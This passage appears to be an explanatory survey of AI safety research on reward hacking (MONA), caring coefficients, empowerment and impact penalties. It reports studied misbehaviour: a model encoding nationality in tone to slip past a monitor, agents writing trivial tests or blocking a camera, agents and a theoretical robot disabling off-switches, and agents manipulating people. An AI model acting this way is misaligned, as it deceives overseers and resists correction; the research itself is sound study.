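Designers also have to draw the causal diagram and decide where one variable ends and another begins. They need to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is difficult when that state is a belief. Choosing what counts as delicate is a moral decision, because the agent ignores its effects on whatever they classify that way.

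### An overseer's foresight

Three years later, Farquhar and an entirely new group of co-authors at Google DeepMind cut the calculation by time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent on the sum of its present and future rewards, so it can learn to spend several steps setting up a trick. MONA trains the agent on the next step alone:

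Score(a) = r(a) + A(a)

Here r(a) is the immediate reward for action a, and A(a) is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing how the action turns out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer.

In the causal diagram, a MONA agent has no instrumental control incentive over any later state or reward, including those of its later self. It does have one over its present rewards, so it may have a motive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

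MONA also gives the agent a reason to avoid harming others, provided that the overseer foresees the harm. If the overseer sees the person standing on the riverbank route and takes off 11 points, the route scores −9.9 and the agent goes the long way. If the overseer doesn't notice the person, the route keeps its 1.1 points and the agent takes it. MONA therefore depends on the overseer watching well enough, whereas a path-specific objective depends on the person being stable.

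Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA passed fewer of its own tests but wrote better code, as measured by separate, hidden tests.

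In the second setting, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model avoided the penalty but still used nationality, by hiding it in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher, it described a low ratio of debt to income and stable work. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, it wrote that her margin was extremely low and that her employment history needed checking.

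This is an agent-mediated effect, because the first step influenced the result only by changing what the same model decided in the second step. MONA removed the model's motive to produce this effect. Changing the applicant's nationality no longer affected the model's results, which were about as good as possible without that information.

In the third setting, a simple agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The game ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in, but an agent that looked only one step ahead didn't.

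The protection depends on how the approval is made. In one version of the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a trial run, in which a frozen copy of the model finished the task and its result became the approval. The hidden signals about nationality came back because the agent now had a motive to steer the frozen copy, though it no longer had one to cooperate with its own later self. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues therefore advise against basing approval on real outcomes, and rank the alternatives by how much each depends on them. At the unsafe end of the ranking, the overseer watches the whole task and rewards the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

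MONA doesn't prevent harm that takes a single step and looks good to the overseer. It may also reduce performance, because the agent won't learn good plans that the overseer can't recognize as good. In January 2025, its inventors didn't recommend it for the systems of the time and suggested better monitoring first. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues also raise a concern that *MONA* didn't test. If developers train many MONA agents and keep those with the best final results, this selection could reward the long plans that the training was meant to exclude.

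Real overseers are also less reliable than the one in the camera game, which used a perfect estimate except where the researchers deliberately added noise. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with a learned one, which predicted how likely each move was to lead to the intended behaviour or to the trick. The results that the MONA team had released for a neural-network version of the game gave Heath a comparison:

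| Training | Used the trick | Did the task as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath's best run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of the agents failed at the task, which Heath attributes to too little training. The absence of the trick is therefore weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe, since an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has had little chance to learn to get two in.

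## Simulated agents that count other agents' prospects

LCDT and path-specific objectives make an agent ignore some of its effects on people. The opposite approach is to reward the agent for how well others can do after it has acted. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, who introduced the caring coefficient, tested this in small simulated worlds. In one of them, an agent that gave others no weight avoided losing 1 point by acting in a way that made another agent lose 90.

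### Adding others' prospects to the reward

In the basic version, the agent works alone and others arrive after it has finished. At each step it earns its ordinary reward, r₁, multiplied by a coefficient α₁. The step that ends its work, leaving the world in state s, also earns an amount that depends on what s is worth to others:

Final reward = α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × F(s)

Here α₂ is the caring coefficient for others, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. F(s) is built from value functions. A value function V gives the total reward that somebody can expect from a given state onwards. The designers list the value functions that later agents might have and give each a probability P(V). Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer three versions of F:

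- **Expected:** Σ P(V) × V(s), the average prospects of whoever comes next.
- **Worst case:** the lowest V(s) on the list.
- **Losses only:** Σ P(V) × min(V(s), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the state in which the agent found the world. The agent loses reward for making things worse but gains none for making them better.

They compared these versions in a world where six agents, who enter at different points, each want to play with the same doll. The acting agent plays first. With no caring term, it takes the doll when it leaves. With the expected version, it puts the doll as close as possible to most of the others. With the worst-case version, it puts the doll where the distance to the furthest agent is smallest. With the losses-only version, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would be worse for one of the six.

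The losses-only version doesn't rule out every harm. V is a single total for each agent, so the acting agent isn't penalized for breaking a colleague's mug if it also washes enough of her plates.

The designers can also give each agent its own coefficient, or count only the agent who would end up worst off. If everyone works at the same time, they add the others' rewards at every step:

Reward = α₁ × r₁ + α₂ × r₂

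where r₂ is the reward that the other agent probably received on that step.

### One key for two agents

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the simultaneous version in Craft World, a grid modelled on the game Minecraft. Two agents enter by the same door. Each needs a hammer, some wood and a key to get into a factory, where it makes a box. It then leaves by another door. There is only one key. An agent loses a point for every step and 100 points if it can't finish.

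Only the acting agent learns. The other follows a fixed rule: it collects what it needs, and if the key is missing it waits at the place near the exit where agents can leave it. With α₁ set to 1, the acting agent learned three different policies, depending on α₂:

| Caring coefficient α₂ | What the acting agent does | Its score | Other agent's score | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
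| 1/90 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The scores explain where the behaviour changes. Leaving with the key is worth −24 − 123α₂ to the acting agent, and returning it on the way out is worth −25 − 33α₂. Returning the key loses 1 point and gains 90α₂, so it is the better choice when α₂ exceeds 1/90. Waiting is worth −33 − 25α₂, which is 8 points less than returning the key on the way out but gains 8α₂, so waiting is better when α₂ exceeds 1.

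This is a measured example of the trade Collman described. Unlike with LCDT, a tiny weight on the other agent's loss is enough here to prevent the trade.

The 90 points also depend on how the researchers scored failure. The other agent loses 123 points when it doesn't finish, and 100 of those are the penalty for not finishing. The remaining 23 are fewer than the 33 it loses when it does finish. Without the penalty, and with the same numbers of steps, both agents would score better if the acting agent left with the key, so no positive coefficient would make it return the key.

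### Caring too much

At a coefficient of 1, the acting agent maximises the sum of the two rewards. Above 1, it will give up more than one point of its own to gain one for the other agent. This did not lower the total reward in the simultaneous test, because waiting moves 8 points from one agent to the other.

In an earlier test in the same world, the other agent arrived only after the acting agent had left. The acting agent could also carry extra wood and a spare hammer to the factory for the other agent, but it lost 12 points for leaving the wood. The researchers trained the acting agent 700 times, raising α₂ from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01. At low values, it returned the key with little or no loss of its own reward. At higher values, it left the key near the entrance and carried the extra materials, which greatly reduced its own reward and helped the other agent only slightly. The average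 reward of the two agents therefore rose and then fell as α₂ increased.

More care for one agent can also mean more trouble for a third. In another grid, three agents want to reach an exit, and each step costs a point. The shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. The acting agent gives itself and the third agent, a passer-by, a coefficient of 1 each:

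| Coefficient for the garden's owner | What the acting agent does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Walks through the garden |
| 1 | Walks around it |
| 10 | Builds a fence, at a cost of 50 points |

The fence also keeps the passer-by out. With a coefficient of 1, building it would lose 50 points and save the owner only 20, so the agent doesn't build it. With a coefficient of 10, the owner's 20 points count as 200, so the agent does. Building the fence becomes worthwhile at a coefficient a little above 2.5, because the passer-by's longer walk also counts against it.

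The fence works by controlling what the passer-by does. When an agent's reward includes others' prospects, the agent gains from steering anyone who affects those prospects. LCDT and path-specific objectives are designed to remove that kind of motive. In the garden, the fence only causes a longer walk, but an agent with this kind of reward could have the same reason to lie to the passer-by about the path.

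### What the designers have to know

In most of these experiments, the acting agent had exact information about the other agents' goals. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate list of value functions could lead the agent to ignore people's needs or to harm them. They suggest that designers might build the list by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they didn't try any of these methods.

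The researchers also gave the other agents fixed policies, because they doubted that a machine could make people cooperate consistently. But a person who noticed that the agent always gives way might start keeping the key for longer, and the experiments can't show what the agent would do then.

Agents' rewards may also be on different scales. If the other agent's designers had set the penalty for failure at 10,000 points instead of 100, returning the key would have gained 9,990 points, and the switching point would have dropped from 1/90 to 1/9,990, even though nothing else had changed. Designers can try to compensate by adjusting the coefficients, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say that suitable values may be hard to determine.

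Finally, the agent may gain by never finishing. In the version where others arrive later, the agent receives their prospects as part of its reward only when it stops. If those prospects are poor, stopping brings a large deduction, which the agent can put off by wandering about. The researchers prove that this won't happen if every step carries a penalty and later rewards count in full, because the penalties for wandering forever would then add up without limit. They offer no such guarantee in general.

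### Imagining oneself in the other's place

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had tried to do without a list of other agents' value functions. Their method builds on deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a neural network. The agent imagines the same scene with its own position and the other agent's swapped, and uses what it has learned about its own rewards to estimate how good the swapped position is. It then chooses by a weighted average:

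β × own value + (1 − β) × value of the swapped position

A "selfishness" β of 1 gives ordinary Q-learning.

In one test, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. When they collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. The robot earns a point for each step it survives, up to 500. Harming the cat removes the only danger in the room, so the more selfish robots learned faster, survived longer and harmed the cat more often. Less selfish robots, with a lower β, learned that collisions were bad for themselves, applied this to the cat, and eventually found ways to survive without hurting it.

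In another test, a robot and a human collect nine batteries. Each gets 1 point for its first battery, 0.9 for its second, and so on. A robot that takes all nine earns 5.4 points, while a split of five and four earns the two a total of 7.4. The rewards were most equal when β was 0.5. With β at 1, the robot hoarded batteries, and with β at 0.25, it ended up with fewer than the human.

The method assumes that what is bad for the agent is bad for others. That is reasonable for collisions but not for everything. As Bussmann and colleagues point out, being plugged into a wall socket is good for a robot but bad for a cat. Their program also gave the robot the cat's location even when the cat was out of sight, and considered only one other agent.

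A kitchen experiment by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues shows how an agent can cause harm by wrongly assuming that others are like itself. The acting agent cooks with peanuts, and the next cook has an allergy. An agent that assumed the next cook would be like itself spent one step cleaning, but the next cook still couldn't use the kitchen. An agent with the right value function spent two steps disinfecting it.

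### Harm through what people believe

An agent can also leave somebody worse off by changing what they know or believe. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines such side effects as changes in knowledge or belief that are not part of the agent's stated objective. For instance, an agent might create a false belief by eating a cake that somebody still expects to find in the fridge. It might also move people's things, so that they no longer know where to find them, or tell people something true that leads them into danger. In a talk of the same name, McIlraith argued that these effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because nobody can inspect a belief the way they can see a broken vase.

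Many of these are agent-mediated effects, since the belief causes harm by changing what the person decides. To count them, Klassen and colleagues replaced V(s) in the reward with V(h, s), where h is everything the person has observed. Two people in the same kitchen can then have different prospects if only one has seen a warning.

In one of their experiments, a robot crosses a kitchen with a wet floor. The human who comes in next can't see that the floor is wet but can see a warning sign. If the robot takes the direct route, it knocks the sign over, and the human slips and loses 10 points. If it goes around the sign, the robot loses 2 points. Klassen and colleagues used a caring coefficient of 4.01, but anything above 0.2 would have made the detour worthwhile. A robot with an ordinary reward took the direct route. So did a robot that had the same caring coefficient but assumed the human could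 see everything, since a human who can see the wet floor doesn't need a sign.

In another experiment, a cupboard contains expired food that the human doesn't know about. If the robot leaves the cupboard open, the human notices the food, eats it and loses 8 points for lost time and illness. The considerate robot uses a step to close the cupboard, which helps the human by hiding the food. Hiding it is harmless here, but the same reward would favour creating a false belief if the human scored better with it. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their formula cannot directly penalise false beliefs. They used a few hand-written human policies, so their experiments provide little evidence about whether a robot could predict the beliefs of real people.

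### Keeping people's options open

Designers may know what people can do without knowing what they want. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues therefore also tried rewarding the agent for leaving others able to do particular tasks. In their example, an agent fetches a package from a mail room and must then store the key in one of three places. Two of the five other agents can enter the nearest place, four the next, and all five the most distant. When the coefficient on the reward for considering others is 1, the agent leaves the key in the nearest place. It chooses the next place when the coefficient is 5 and the most distant when it is 25.

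The coefficient determines how many extra steps the agent will take to help others. Moving the key from the second place to the third lets one more agent in five use it. This adds 1 point at a coefficient of 5 and 5 points at a coefficient of 25, while each extra step subtracts a point. At a coefficient of 5, one agent loses access to the mail room because including it would take a few extra steps and so lose more than the 1 point gained.

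Empowerment is a more general measure of this kind that doesn't need a list of tasks. It measures how much a person's actions determine what happens next. In the version used to train assistants, it is the mutual information between a person's actions and the later state of the world, which is how much an observer would learn about that state by knowing what the person did. Someone who chooses at random between four directions, each leading to a different square, has 2 bits of empowerment. If boxes block all four directions, that person has none.

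*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) adapts the idea to writing code. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch of code that is predictable enough, as measured by a language model, and then stop. This spares the programmer the routine parts and leaves them to make the next real decision. The method doesn't require guessing what the programmer is trying to build.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warned that empowerment, as an abstract measure, might respond to features of the world that nobody wants to control. For example, an assistant could increase people's empowerment by giving them control over the colour of the mail room's walls.

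### Helping one person at another's expense

Most work on empowerment involved only an assistant and one human. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a bystander and found that an assistant trained to empower one person can greatly reduce the empowerment of another. They later expanded the study as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025).

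In the expanded study, a user and a bystander walk towards goals on a grid of 5 by 5 squares with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learns either to maximise the user's empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal. Neither objective includes the bystander. Yang and colleagues say that the assistant disempowers the bystander if it leaves them with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random would. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and recorded how often this happened:

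| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results when the assistant could only push and pull, but they differed sharply once it could freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant trained on the user's goal froze the bystander repeatedly when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that hindered the user. The empowerment-trained assistant already modeled the bystander as moving at random, so it had less to gain by freezing them. A stronger assistant was therefore not always worse for the bystander.

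The percentages combine harm with failure to help. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box.

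The rates also depend on how the program built the layouts. It looked for starting positions where boxes could trap the user, which gave the assistant something to do, and it measured empowerment only three steps ahead. They are useful for comparing objectives and abilities within this test, but they aren't estimates of how often a household robot would disempower a visitor.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose. Suppose η is how many more times the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense than the random assistant does, with later actions counting for less. If the bystander loses at least δ from each such action and gains at most ε from everything else the assistant does, it ends up worse off whenever η × δ is greater than ε. For example, if η is 5 and each action loses the bystander at least 0.4 bits, the total loss is at least 2 bits,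 so gains of 1.5 bits elsewhere can't make up for it. The proof is little more than adding up gains and losses, but it shows that occasional opportunities to harm the bystander matter less than how regularly the assistant takes them.

The obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which amounts to a caring coefficient of 1. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts. An assistant trained only to empower the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose significantly, while the user's fell. In Craft World, by contrast, the acting agent lost only one point by returning the key. Yang and colleagues know of no correct way to weight the user's empowerment against the bystander's, and they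 point out that with many bystanders the assistant would have to know what each one can do.

### Limiting trades between people

Under a plain sum of empowerment, an assistant can take the bystander's last bit if the user gains slightly more than one bit. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an objective that limits such trades. It develops the approach of *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which gave a "cautious assessment" that gently maximising human power might be safer than directly pursuing a utility function. The 2026 paper contains proofs and worked cases but no experiments.

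The robot in their theory has no task of its own. It doesn't estimate what people currently want, but it does need a model of how they would act if they had various goals. From this it calculates C, the probability that a person would reach a given goal, reduced for delay. A person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals the person might have. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, someone who can be sure of reaching either of two goals has 1 bit of power, while someone with an even chance at each of four goals has none.

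The power of a group is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people. A person with no power adds 1 to this sum, and a person with unlimited power adds 0. The sum therefore mostly reflects the people with the least power, and a higher ξ protects them more. (The full objective also covers later times and uncertainty.)

Suppose several people have 1 bit each and the robot could take one person's bit to give the others more. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to the others can make up for this loss if there are at most 2^ξ − 1 of them, which is one other person when ξ = 1 and three when ξ = 2. If there are more, large enough gains can outweigh the loss. For example, with ξ = 1 and two others, the sum that the robot tries to lower starts at 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Taking one person's bit raises that person's share to 1, but the trade still lowers the sum if the other two end up with more than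 2 bits each, or more than four sure options. To protect one person from the combined gains of a million others, designers would need a ξ of about 20.

This rules out some of the trades that a plain sum allows. Since C never exceeds 1, it also prevents anyone from gaining extra weight by declaring enormous rewards. Heitzig and Potham accept that such strong protection may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

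They also work out how the robot would behave in simple situations. It would offer people a limited menu, since a long one leads to mistakes. It would sometimes ask people to confirm an order, because they may have given it by mistake. In one case, where people err 10% of the time and the discount for delay is 1% per step, the robot asks once and then obeys.

A less welcome consequence is that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals, for instance by causing mutual distrust that stops them cooperating. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about others and what the robot's own model predicts. The robot might also do research whose results only it can understand, and so gain more power than the people it is helping. If its model of people is inaccurate, it may choose actions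 that only appear to empower them. This is one reason Heitzig and Potham have it favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one.

Under the theory, the robot also has a reason to interfere with its off-switch. In one case, a person has a button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it, and has more power while the robot is helping. In most settings the robot keeps the pause button working, but not if pausing or destruction is too likely or the person relies too much on its help. It disables the destroy button because destruction would end that help permanently. It does so even if the person has a good reason to press the button, since its objective doesn't include what the person wants.

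## Penalties for impact, and what they do to other agents

A caring coefficient works only if the designers can say what other agents want, or at least what they can do. An impact penalty avoids this requirement by lowering an agent's reward whenever the agent changes the world, whoever the change affects, in the hope that an agent that changes little will harm little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof about holding omitted attributes constant gives this hope some support. But the designers still have to decide what counts as a change, and a bad choice can make the agent interfere with other people in the same world.

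### Measuring the change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form:

Total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the ordinary reward, s is the state of the world after the agent acts, and s′ is a baseline state, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The deviation d measures how far s is from s′, and the weight β sets how much d matters.

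The weight β lets the agent make changes that its task requires. Suppose breaking a vase and breaking some eggs each count as a deviation of 0.1, and β is 30, so the agent loses 3 points for either one. It will walk around the vase if the detour loses it only 1 point, but it will still break the eggs if the omelette earns it 50.

One simple deviation measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Its flaw is that the first irreversible act already incurs the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which averages over every possible state x:

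d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) is between 0 and 1 and measures how easily the agent could get from s to x, and n is the number of states. The agent incurs a penalty for each state that has become harder to reach than it would have been from the baseline.

Both measures were tested in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so the simple measure penalized both equally and the agent chose the corner. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route, because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

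### Preserving the ability to do other things

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a list of auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue, and charges it for changing how well it could pursue them:

Reward = r − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could earn on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as it could. ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 points if the agent does nothing. If an action lowers one to 4 and raises the other to 12, the sizes of the changes add up to 6 + 2 = 8 points, out of a total of 20. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the agent loses 0.67 × 8/20, or about 0.27 points.

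Turner and colleagues generally used 30 random auxiliary goals, and found that as few as five were enough. In one of their gridworlds, a person paces back and forth across the agent's path. An ordinary agent went straight to its goal and bumped into the person, but the agent with the penalty reached the goal without hitting them.

The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that disables its off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, which is a large gain. In the tests, a version that penalized only losses disabled the switch, and the full version left it alone. But the full version planned with a perfect model of its world. A version that learned without a model also disabled the switch unless λ was above 1, and with λ that high the agent never completed its task of reaching the goal.

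A third method pays the agent for what it could still do later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, add this amount to the reward:

β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, and Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do it starting from s, with slower completion worth less. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and a small fraction before that. In a puzzle with two coins to collect and two boxes in the way, agents with no extra reward pushed both boxes into positions they could never leave. The future-task agent trapped neither box when its extra reward was calculated exactly. When a neural network estimated that reward instead, the agent trapped about one box every two games. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and the agent using the network trapped about one box per game.

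### Whose abilities count

All three formulas measure what the acting agent could do. They protect other people only where those people need the same things as the agent.

For example, a robot shares a storeroom with a colleague and might be given any of four tasks next. One of them, fetching a box from the top shelf, requires the ladder. The robot's score includes the fraction of the four tasks that remain possible, multiplied by a weight of 20. Driving over the ladder would save the robot 1 point, but breaking it would make one task impossible and lose 5 points. The robot therefore drives around the ladder, so the colleague can still use it.

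The next day, the robot can save 1 point by hanging the ladder on a high hook that it can reach and she can't. It can still do all four tasks, so it loses nothing and hangs up the ladder. Adding "the colleague has the box" to the list of tasks wouldn't help her. The robot could bring her the box if that were its task, so the formula counts this outcome as available, even though nobody has asked the robot to bring it.

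The pacing person in the gridworld was safe for the same reason as the first ladder. A collision removes the person from the grid, after which the agent can no longer bring about any state with a person in it. The penalty protects people's bodies as it would protect furniture, but it does much less to protect their plans.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also criticizes future tasks and attainable utility preservation because the futures they protect are the agent's own options. The design it proposes first rules out actions that are unacceptable for the recipient of care, then chooses among the rest. This requires knowing what harms the recipient, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

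### Choosing the baseline

The baseline matters as much as the measure. The obvious choice, the world as it was when the agent started, can lead the agent to interfere with people. In a gridworld called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it. Once the person has eaten, no state with the dish in it is reachable, and an agent that compares the present with the start is penalized for that loss. Krakovna and colleagues found in 2018 that relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the dish off the belt when they used this baseline. Similarly, the agent in *Conservative Agency* blocked a pallet on its way to a person when it used the starting-state baseline.

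Comparing with a world where the agent never acted removes this problem, since the person eats the dish in that world too, but it creates another. Suppose the agent earns 50 points for saving a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the measure keeps penalizing the agent while the vase is intact. With several of the measures tested, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

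The stepwise baseline of Turner and colleagues compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent is then penalized only once for saving the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue. To catch delayed harm, the program also predicts what would follow each option if the agent did nothing afterwards.

| Baseline | What the agent's world is measured against | Fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
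| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent blocks other people's changes |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent may undo its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | The agent need not stop harm it has already set in motion |

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the last fault in 2020 with an agent that opens a door to go to the shops, after which the wind blows in and breaks a vase. The plant-room robot has the same problem if it opened the door itself. Suppose the risk to a visitor deducts 5 points and shutting the door takes 1. With the stepwise baseline, the robot pays the 5 points when it opens the door, whatever it does later. On its way out, an open door is what doing nothing would produce, so the robot totals −5 if it leaves the door open and −6 if it shuts it. Measured against a world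 in which it never came, leaving the door open gives −5 and shutting it gives −1, so it shuts the door. (This assumes that an injured visitor reduces the robot's own abilities by enough to matter.)

They therefore went back to the inaction baseline for future tasks, and used it as a filter. The agent gets credit for a future task only up to the level it would have reached by following a default policy, such as doing nothing. In a world without randomness, the term Vᵢ(s) becomes

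min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′))

where s′ is where the default policy would have led by now. Saving the sushi earns nothing, because the agent couldn't have used the dish under the default policy either.

They also defined an extra reward as creating an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, some policy scores better than the default. They proved that the filtered version never creates this incentive in a world without randomness. In Sushi, the exact agent interfered once per game without the filter and never with it. The neural-network version interfered an average of 0.64 times per game without the filter and 0.05 times with it.

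These tests leave gaps. The 2020 experiments didn't include the vase on the belt, where the inaction baseline had failed two years earlier. Doing nothing is also a poor default for some machines. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so an agent measured against that baseline could spill coffee in the car without penalty. The person in Sushi eats whatever arrives and never reacts to the agent.

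### Paying for other people's choices

People can react to what an agent does, which creates a difficulty for impact penalties that objects such as vases don't. In one example from 2018, an agent faces two buttons, one that razes a city for 0.001 points of utility and one that doesn't. The agent razes the city if there is no penalty, but almost any penalty for departing from inaction prevents this, because the destruction follows directly from pressing the button. The penalty works as long as the agent makes only one choice and nobody else acts.

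Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a filter to a technician. With the new filter, the technician can restart the machines and rearrange the room, which would count as 15 points of impact. The robot could lock the technician out after the delivery, which would count as 1 point of impact. Or it could talk the technician into knocking down a wall, which would gain the robot 0.1 points by shortening its next trip and count as 20 points of impact.

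| Plan | Robot pays for everything that follows | Robot pays only for its own acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliver the filter | −5 | 10 |
| Deliver it, then lock the technician out | 9 | 9 |
| Deliver it and have the wall knocked down | −24.9 | 10.1 |

If the robot is penalized for everything that follows from its delivery, it locks the technician out. Researchers call such an agent clingy, because it stops other people from changing things as well as restraining itself. If the robot isn't penalized for what the technician decides, it leaves the technician free to work, but it can also avoid the penalty by getting the technician to do damage on its behalf. It could use threats as well as persuasion. For example, an agent could frighten someone into pressing the button that razes the city.

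Like LCDT, the second arrangement leaves out harm that passes through another agent's decision. But LCDT also leaves out benefits that pass through that decision, so an LCDT robot would have no reason to ask. The robot in the table counts the 0.1 points it gains through the technician's choice and ignores the 20 points of damage, so unlike an LCDT robot, it has a motive to manipulate the technician.

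The stepwise baseline avoids part of the dilemma. If the robot predicts the technician's work, it loses 15 points on delivery, and locking the door later wouldn't restore them. The robot therefore has no reason to lock anyone out, though it may refuse to deliver the filter at all. If it doesn't predict the work, the work becomes part of the next baseline and the robot is never penalized for it. The rule that keeps the robot from interfering with the technician also makes it leave the plant-room door open.

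A rule between the two extremes would penalize the robot for manipulating the technician but not for giving the technician a filter. Both actions change what the technician does, so the designers would have to specify which kinds of influence are acceptable. They would also have to specify which parts of the world are agents, as LCDT's designers must. An impact penalty was attractive because it seemed to require no such judgements.

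### Side effects in SafeLife

The gridworlds above each test one fault and usually have one right answer. SafeLife, a set of test environments built by Wainwright and Eckersley, is larger and less predictable. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has. The agent must build patterns of living cells in marked places and then reach an exit. Green patterns already on the board can get in its way, and the reward doesn't depend on what happens to them.

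The program scores side effects by running the board for another 1,000 steps after the agent finishes and comparing the result with a board on which the agent never existed. The score ranges from 0, if the agent leaves every green cell alone, to 1, if it destroys them all. In one example, an agent scored 4/7 because it placed a cell next to a stable pattern and so destroyed four of the seven green cells on the board.

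In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh trained agents in SafeLife with two common methods, deep Q-learning (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the agent's policy directly. Neither method had an impact penalty. They tested each on 13,000 boards.

| Agent | Training steps | Boards completed | Average side-effect score |
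| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 5 million | 4.3% | 0.229 |
| DQN | 10 million | 9.8% | 0.268 |
| DQN | 30 million | 29.9% | 0.247 |
| PPO | 5 million | 68.2% | 0.324 |
| PPO | 10 million | 67.8% | 0.241 |
| PPO | 30 million | 70.9% | 0.243 |
| Random actions | none | 9.7% | 0.688 |

The agent with the lowest score hardly ever finished its task. More training made the agents more capable but not reliably safer. However, the scores varied so much from board to board that the small differences mean little.

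With PPO, side effects rose as the agent's reward increased from zero to about 40% of the maximum, then fell as the reward approached the maximum. Burden and colleagues suggest that the agent does most damage when it only partly knows what to do, because a stuck agent disturbs little and one that knows the way goes straight to its goal. Side effects also tended to rise with game length and with how much of the board the agent visited.

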